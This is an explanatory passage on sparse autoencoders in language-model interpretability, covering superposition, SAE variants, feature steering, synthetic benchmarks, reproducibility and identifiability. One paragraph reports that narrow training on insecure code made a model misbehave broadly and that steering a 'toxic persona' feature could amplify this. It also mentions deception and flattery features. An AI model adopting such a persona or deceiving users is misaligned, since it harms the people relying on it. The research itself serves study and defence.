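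Coarse coding and superposition differ mainly in which items share a unit. In coarse coding, neighbouring positions share units, which helps because they usually need similar responses. Hinton and colleagues considered the method useful only if the right response to a feature is the average of the right responses to its neighbours. For items other than positions, they advised assigning a unit a set of items that have something in common. In superposition, features can share units just because they rarely occur together, and the network then has to filter out the effects of the overlap. Elhage and colleagues also calculated when sharing is beneficial and showed that training produces such arrangements without a designer.

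Chris Olah's note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two strategies, composition and superposition. To represent four shapes in four colours, a local code needs 16 units, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, four for shapes and four for colours, so whatever a network learns about red applies to every red shape. A dense code needs only four on-off units, with a different pattern for each coloured shape, but most of the colours can't be picked out by any weighted sum of those units.

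These strategies compete for the same capacity. A network with m on-off units can represent m features that combine freely, or up to 2ᵐ items if only one is ever present at a time. *Parallel Distributed Processing* had credited distributed codes with both good generalization and efficient use of units, but according to Olah, no code can fully achieve both. Sparse features allow a compromise because most of their possible combinations never occur.

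### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer stores features in superposition, each of its activation patterns is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Finding those directions is then the problem that Olshausen and Field solved for patches of photographs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to language models using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) independently did the same.

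Let x be the activations of one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The encoder computes the activation of each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds x from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ is the pattern that the encoder looks for, dᵢ is the direction that the decoder adds, and b and cᵢ are learned constants. The number of features is usually several times the number of dimensions of x. Training minimizes

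L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours explanations with little total activity. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ so that rescaling alone cannot lower it, a problem that also arises in the sparse coding of images. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best activations for each image. An SAE calculates them in one step, which is much faster but less powerful. In the triangle example, features 1 and 2 together produce the pattern (0.5, 0.87). A search for the sparsest non-negative combination gives both features the value 1. An encoder that uses the triangle's own directions gives each the value 0.5, and no choice of encoder weights gives the correct values for all the features alone and all the pairs.

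Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as an advantage. A stronger method might recover features that the language model cannot access, since the model's layers also apply only weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions.

### Variants

The penalty has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. If a feature's true activation is a and its direction has length 1, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the SAE reports 0.9. Most later variants, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews, separate the decision about whether a feature is present from the estimate of its strength:

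| Variant | How it decides which features are active |
|---|---|
| Gated | A separate set of weights makes a yes-or-no decision |
| JumpReLU | Each feature has a learned threshold, and values above it pass unchanged |
| Top-k | Only the k largest activations for each token remain |
| Batch top-k | The budget applies to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others |

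Top-k is the easiest to tune because the researcher sets the number of active features directly, commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU has produced the most accurate reconstructions at a given level of sparsity, but it needs the most tuning.

An SAE reconstructs its own input, but a transcoder takes the input to a block of hidden units inside the language model and predicts the block's output. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation rather than the model's state at one point. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers, or for two models that a researcher wants to compare.

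### Labelling, scoring and altering a feature

Training produces numbered features without names. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Hinton named the family-tree units in the same way, but a large SAE has millions of features.

A feature's label can be wrong in two ways. The feature may be active when the concept is absent (low specificity) or inactive when the concept is present (low sensitivity). For a feature that seems to represent Arabic script, a program can check both by identifying the characters. For more abstract features, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well passages fitted a label. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about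 the concept.

To test whether the model uses a feature, an experimenter changes its activation from f to a new value f′ by adding (f′ − f)dᵢ to the layer's activations, then runs the later layers. Setting f′ to zero removes the feature, and setting it high is called clamping or steering. An SAE is trained only to reproduce activations, without access to the model's output, so its training objective does not guarantee that an edit will change the output as expected from the feature's label. If the output does change that way, this is evidence that the model uses the feature.

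### A one-layer model, 2023

Bricken and colleagues began with a single-layer transformer with a block of 512 hidden units. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation patterns from this block, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25 per cent when the feature was barely active to 98 per cent when it was strongly active. The feature missed some Arabic tokens, such as a common prefix meaning "the", which activated another feature instead.

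Nobody could have found this feature by inspecting individual units, because its direction gave substantial weight to 27 of them, and the unit most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the team clamped it to its highest observed value, the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 with Arabic script.

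Together, the features captured much, but not all, of what the block does. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the block provides. With the largest SAE, it kept 94.5 per cent.

The number of features affected what each one represented. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the passages and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. They had not been looking for this distinction, and a probe would have found it only if someone had thought to test for it.

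Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features, which smaller SAEs summarize. Without knowing that set, a researcher cannot say whether the model has one base64 feature, three or many.

### Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used activations from the middle of the model, taken from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. These are the results for their three SAEs:

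| Features | Share that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% |

The largest autoencoder had roughly 12 million working features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Many features were abstract. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text. When the team clamped this feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

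Two features for computer code allowed more exact tests. The first responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other errors, such as division by zero. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made the model invent an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

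Another feature responded to functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies its inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2, but with the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and said that the function returns a sum. This is strong evidence for the label by the standard of use, because amplifying an addition feature should change the answer to exactly 3.

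But activations of five or ten times the normal maximum never occur when the model runs without intervention. These tests show that later layers respond to a direction in the expected way, but they are weaker evidence that the model relies on it at ordinary strengths. An estimate of each feature's influence gave further evidence for the addition feature, ranking it among the top ten when the model processed code containing an addition function. Templeton and colleagues also chose their four introductory examples for being easy to interpret, so these do not represent the average feature.

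They also found features related to deception, flattery and dangerous weapons. They cautioned against reading much into the existence of these features, because a model needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar.

### The model's features and the world's factors

SAEs took from the PDP networks the aim of discovering factors without labels, and took their method from the sparse coding of images. Olshausen and Field's program learned from photographs and was meant to find factors in the scenes, such as edges. An SAE instead learns from the activations of an already trained network, and is meant to find whatever that network computes with.

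That target need not be a factor of the world. The separate base64 features for letters and digits are an example. The program that splits text into tokens joins neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. Tracking this helps a model predict the next token, but the distinction comes from how its text was split. Othello is a milder case, where the network represented discs as "mine" and "yours" while the researchers had been looking for black and white.

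The change also affects how researchers can check the result. They can't compare an SAE's features with the true factors of English text, but they can alter a feature and run the model again, which they can't do with the causes of a photograph. A feature's direction can count towards alignment because the SAE finds it without labels. It meets the standard only if the feature represents one thing, and the weak activations of the Arabic feature show how hard that is to establish. Uniqueness is even harder to establish, because researchers choose the number of features and the sparsity penalty.

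### How laboratories use the method now

Anthropic shifted its focus from single features towards the connections between them. In 2025 its researchers introduced cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the researchers replace the model's blocks of hidden units with these features. For a given prompt, they also hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction for the remaining error, so the replacement matches the original model exactly on that prompt. They can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the answer.

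These graphs explain one prompt at a time, partly because of superposition. In the triangle example, a later unit that reads feature 1 through the weights (1, 0) also receives −0.5 from each of the other two features, although those connections may serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, Anthropic, 2025) calls such connections interference weights and states that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, so their connections contribute nothing. A description of the whole model has to separate meaningful connections from accidental ones, which Olah and colleagues regard as a central problem.

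Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025, after ordinary linear probes did better than probes based on SAE features at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The company still released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 3 models, later that year.

OpenAI had earlier scaled top-k SAEs to GPT-4. In 2025 it used them to investigate why training a model on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Its researchers found a "toxic persona" feature and could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour by steering that feature. They have also trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each unit has few connections to trace. Bricken and colleagues had tried and failed to build a network that was interpretable from the start by making its activations sparse.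 The OpenAI researchers hope to do so with sparse weights instead.

Other researchers now adapt the language model to the SAE. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one group in 2026 trained the two together while keeping the feature directions nearly at right angles to one another, which makes the features easier to recover uniquely. Another approach trains a language model to describe activations in words instead of using a list of features. In one 2026 test, however, AI agents using such tools predicted how a model would behave under changed conditions no better than they did by reading the transcripts alone.

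Google DeepMind's result is stronger evidence against using SAEs to detect known factors than against using them to discover unknown ones. The team could already name and label harmful intent, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends supervised methods such as probes in such cases. OpenAI's discovery of the persona feature is closer to the original purpose of SAEs, because the researchers began with unexplained behaviour and had no label for its cause.

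## Testing sparse autoencoders against known factors and random baselines

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers also test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from features they chose.

### Good reconstructions from wrong features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction. Each activation was a weighted sum of the active features, 20 on average. They trained four SAE designs on these activations (top-k, batch top-k, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), and gave each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the input using only its own features, which encourages the smallest group to learn the most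 general ones.

In the more realistic of two settings, the most common features were active in about one pattern in 16 and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but top-k recovered 43 per cent of the true features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Explained variance was therefore not a reliable measure of how many true features an SAE had recovered.

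This is partly because some features are active much more often than others. The features have similar strengths, so each contributes variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. The most common 8 per cent of the features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, so an SAE that finds only those can get most of the way to 71 per cent.

But Korznikov and colleagues got the same result when they made all the features equally common. Three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, and batch top-k recovered just 3 of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The likely reason here is that, with so many directions in so few dimensions, some will partly align with any activation pattern by chance. The closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions will usually have a cosine of about 0.35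 with the pattern, and so account for 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of its squared length. If a search could keep removing 12 per cent of the remainder, 20 directions would account for 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92 per cent, although none of them had anything to do with how the pattern arose.

Top-k recovered 99.9 per cent of the equally common features. Korznikov and colleagues think Top-k's strict limit on the number of active features makes training less likely to reach alternative solutions.

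### Baselines with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on real language models would score lower on the usual metrics if part of the SAE were random. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values. In a third version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

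The probing score measures how well the single best feature predicts a labelled concept such as sentiment, where guessing would give 0.5. For the editing score, the experimenters might transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. These are the results for batch top-k SAEs in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

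| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close. They measure how accurately a language model can use a feature's label to predict which passages activate the feature. The scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization.

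These baselines are only partly random, because training can still shape the other half of each SAE. Even the restricted decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starts, can learn a good deal. For example, a direction can consist of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a true feature at right angles to it. Its cosine with the true feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the probing score fell to 0.637, leaving the SAE with less than two-thirds of the trained version's lead over guessing.

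The trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, although the differences were often small. An edit that changes nothing still earns about half the maximum editing score, because it preserves all the other facts. On Llama, one failed baseline explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

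Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against SAEs. An interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features if a largely random SAE scores 0.88. Heap and coworkers had already found in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can still yield features with plausible explanations, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Tony Plate had warned Elman of a similar problem with cluster trees.

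### A larger artificial test

Real features are unlikely to be independent random directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where about 34 features are active at a time. Most features are arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a golden retriever must be a dog, and at most one of a parent's four children can be active at once. Features are also randomly correlated. Because there are many more features than dimensions, their directions overlap, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

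Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving the SAE only 4,096 features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the models do. An SAE with too few features can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several of the model's features into one of its own. Suppose the SAE has a feature for "dog" but none for "golden retriever", the two directions are at right angles, and a quarter of dogs are golden retrievers. If both features have a strength of 1 when active, a pure dog direction gives an average squared error of 0.25 on inputs with dogs. Adding a quarter of the retriever direction to it reduces the error to 0.19.

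Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored the SAEs by matching each SAE feature with the closest true feature and comparing when the two were active. Precision is the share of the SAE feature's activations that occur when the true feature is active, and recall is the share of the true feature's activations that the SAE feature detects. The F1 score combines the two and equals 1 only if both are perfect. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. Probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974, so the SAEs' inputs contained enough information for a higher score. Allowing more features to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

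Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but were poor at finding the true features. Their encoder chooses features one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the input. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, as expected from the crowding calculation. The encoder was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

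The test was as favourable as possible in one respect, because every feature was a direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the designs and their training are at fault, not just the assumption that models represent features as directions. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the scores may not apply to real models. The ranking of designs also depends on the details of the test. Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on SynthSAEBench with different settings and a slightly different measure.

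### Checking the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) used the artificial data to test six measures from SAEBench, the standard benchmark collection. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the data and added an "oracle" that used the true directions and returned their exact activations.

One measure, spurious correlation removal, starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. The experimenter removes the SAE features most associated with being male and measures how much of the bias disappears. With the usual ten features removed, the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 500 were removed, SAEs closer to the truth tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64).

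Targeted probe perturbation did no better. It removes the features most important for recognizing one class, such as nurses, and checks whether recognition of other classes stays intact. At the usual setting, its rank correlation with recovery of the known factors was −0.03. With 500 features removed, both measures fell as SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Probing with a few features tracked true recovery much better, with a correlation of 0.76 when probes used four features to detect a single true one. But it also distinguished poorly between good SAEs. Probes that used 16 features detected a true feature with more than 99 per cent accuracy on almost every SAE, although the average cosine between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

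Chanin also compared four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times on Gemma 2 2B. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three repetitions. Developers usually choose between SAEs about as similar as these, so some reported improvements may be luck. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or editing against known features, because the artificial data involve no text or language model.

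### Do the same features come back?

An SAE's features, like the hidden units of the three NETtalk networks, can depend on the random starting weights. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting weights shared only about 30 per cent of their features, according to Chanin.

The share of features that reappear across training runs depends on the model, the SAE and the definition of a match. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and counted a feature as repeated if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Paulo and Belrose had used a stricter test, which counted a feature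 as repeated only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE.

Patrick Leask and his coauthors trained SAEs with different numbers of features and concluded in 2025 that the features are not "canonical", meaning not the one natural set of parts. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, the features change with the size of the SAE, and one can merge features from SAEs of different sizes. If the features keep changing as the SAE grows, there is less reason to expect the ideal set that Bricken and colleagues conjectured.

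Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million. For each feature, they matched the encoder and the decoder with the reference separately. The table gives the percentage of features for which both matches led to the same counterpart, and the percentage for which both cosines were also above 0.7:

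| Training tokens | Batch top-k, same counterpart | Batch top-k, close match | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 | 85.3 | 47.3 |

A feature and its counterpart in another run can have different meanings. In one pair with moderately similar directions, the feature in the smaller run responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with very similar directions, both features responded to comparatives such as those followed by "than".

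Reconstruction, by contrast, was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and more data did not consistently improve most of the other benchmark scores. An SAE can therefore perform like the reference even when most of its features are different.

These percentages may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder directions stay close to their starting points early in training, so starting from the same weights would make the runs more likely to agree later.

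Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features as the data grow. But the proof assumes that the best solution is unique and that training finds it. If several solutions are equally good, the two SAEs can learn different features no matter how much data there is.

### When an SAE's features are unique

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out conditions under which the solution is nearly unique.

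Nelson and colleagues first prove an impossibility result. Two training runs can learn the same directions and produce encoders that reconstruct every input equally well but report different active features. Their proof uses directions like A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.89, 0.45) and D = (0.45, 0.89), where two features may be active at once. The pattern (1, 1) is A + B, but it is also 0.75C + 0.75D, so one encoder could report A and B while the other reports C and D.

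To avoid this, the active directions must not overlap too much. Take all the features that are active for either of two inputs. For any list of strengths z on these features, the theorem requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D now stands for the whole table of directions, so ‖Dz‖² is the squared length of the resulting pattern. If the directions are at right angles, δ (delta) is zero. If two of them have a cosine of 0.9, strengths of 1 and −1 nearly cancel. Then ‖z‖² is 2 but ‖Dz‖² is only 0.2, so δ must be at least 0.9.

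This condition makes the activations unique once the directions are known. If two sets of strengths, z and z′, produce the same pattern, then D(z − z′) is zero. When δ is below 1, the left-hand inequality then implies that z and z′ are equal.

Two further conditions determine the features' directions. First, for every feature, there must be pairs of inputs that share that feature and no other, so no two features can always occur together. Second, for each set of active features, the strengths must vary freely enough to fill the space that the features span. Inputs with features 1 and 2 active then fill one plane, inputs with features 1 and 3 active fill another, and the planes meet only along the direction of feature 1. Any other SAE that meets the conditions must also place a feature along that line.

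Finally, both SAEs must reconstruct almost every input accurately. The theorem then guarantees that two independently trained SAEs have nearly the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign, and that the differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero. It does not guarantee that the features are the ones the language model uses. While checking the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak and replaced it.

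Earlier theorems addressed the true features directly, under strong assumptions about sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a large enough SAE recovers these features uniquely when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once. As in the triangle example, a ReLU can then remove all the interference. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness when the number of features is unknown, but assumes that each data point contains a limited number of features and that there are at least as many data points as features.

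### Do trained SAEs meet the conditions?

Nelson and colleagues changed the top-k SAE in three steps to bring it closer to their conditions. They allowed negative activations, then added a penalty on overlap between directions that are active together, then replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. On artificial data with random directions, two runs of the final version shared almost all of their 40 active features, compared with about eight for ordinary top-k. The built-in features could be negative, which put ordinary top-k at a disadvantage it did not have in Korznikov's experiment.

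The results were less orderly on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table converts the reported overlap into an approximate number of shared features out of 40:

| SAE | Squared error | Active features shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.166 | 23 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 31 |
| Also with the overlap penalty | 0.179 | 28 |
| Also with the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 22 |

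The inputs have a length of 1, so all these SAEs fail to reconstruct roughly 15 to 18 per cent of the squared length. The theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small. The version with the lowest error agreed least on which features were active. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution. All three new versions agreed better than top-k on activation strengths, but Nelson and colleagues describe the agreement on real activations as "far from perfect".

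### Useful without being unique

Defenders of SAEs can reply that much of the instability does not matter in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the GPT-2 SAEs and found that the stable ones carried most of what was needed for reconstruction and next-token prediction. Removing four times as many unstable features had much less effect. Unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles.

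The unstable features from different runs spanned nearly the same part of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. This suggests that each run found different axes within a shared region, as two analysts might for the school tests. However, the region took up about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, so finding it again is much easier than finding the same feature again.

How much uniqueness matters depends on how the features are used. Any set of features that works is enough for reconstructing activations or steering a model. A claim that the model itself contains a feature for deception needs more support, because another SAE might divide the same activity differently. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that features are reproducible whenever researchers study them individually.

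Newer designs may also solve part of the problem. Top-k SAEs did well in Korznikov's artificial test, and Matryoshka SAEs did well in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs and used the most stable ones to initialize new SAEs, which made the features more reproducible with little loss in reconstruction quality. But top-k lost its clear advantage on Gemma, where partly random baselines were again competitive with the fully trained version. As long as the benchmarks cannot distinguish between similar SAEs, it will be difficult to tell which changes are improvements.

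Interventions offer evidence that does not depend on matching features between SAEs. Templeton and colleagues' addition experiment, for example, changed only one feature, and its result supports that feature's label whether or not another SAE would have found the same feature. This evidence holds even though partly random SAEs score well on the editing test. That test uses labelled examples to learn which feature values to transfer, and it can combine many features, so a good score is only weak evidence about any one of them.

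Still, a successful intervention does not establish what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops the birds from singing, but their singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region also disrupts other circuits, so the loss of song does not show what the region itself contributes. In language models too, later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head. Hu and colleagues recommend choosing interventions for which rival explanations predict different results.

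### Rival explanations of one network

Even a complete record of a network's activity may fit more than one explanation. Suppose a network has two inputs, each on or off, and its output should be on only when exactly one input is on. Its first hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, and its second if both are. The output is the first unit minus the second. One explanation is that the network checks two conditions, "at least one" and "not both". Another is that the two hidden units together count how many inputs are on, and the output comes on when the count is 1.

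Both accounts fit all four possible inputs. They also make the same predictions if an experimenter replaces the whole hidden layer with its state from another input, but different ones if the experimenter turns on only the second hidden unit, which no input does. The count would then be 1, so the output should come on, but the output is actually −1. This favours the account with two conditions, though one could object that an explanation need not cover states that never occur.

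No intervention can distinguish between some rival accounts. In the example with the directions A to D, increasing A by 1 changes the activations exactly as increasing C by 1.49 and decreasing D by 0.75 does. Later layers receive only the activations, so they respond identically under either description. An analyst may prefer the description with fewer changes, but this is an additional criterion, like those Thurstone needed to choose the axes in factor analysis.

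In 2025 Méloux and coauthors made the general case that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, summarize that finding as a many-to-many relationship, in which one circuit (the part of a network that produces a behaviour) can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. The problem arises both when researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network and when they start with a circuit and try to interpret it.

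Sun and Toneva therefore asked the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, without having to identify how either works. They wrote six algorithms for checking that a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. All were at least 96 per cent accurate, so no one could tell from a network's accuracy which algorithm it used.

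The test compares the networks' internal representations. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles the first. The score is near 1 when the networks can't be distinguished this way and near 0 when they can. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01.

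They also applied the test to language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task with different circuits. The average score was 0.13 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 for pairs within the two families, although two cross-family pairs were unexpectedly similar. A result like this could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, but they would still have to choose between the explanations that fit the small model.
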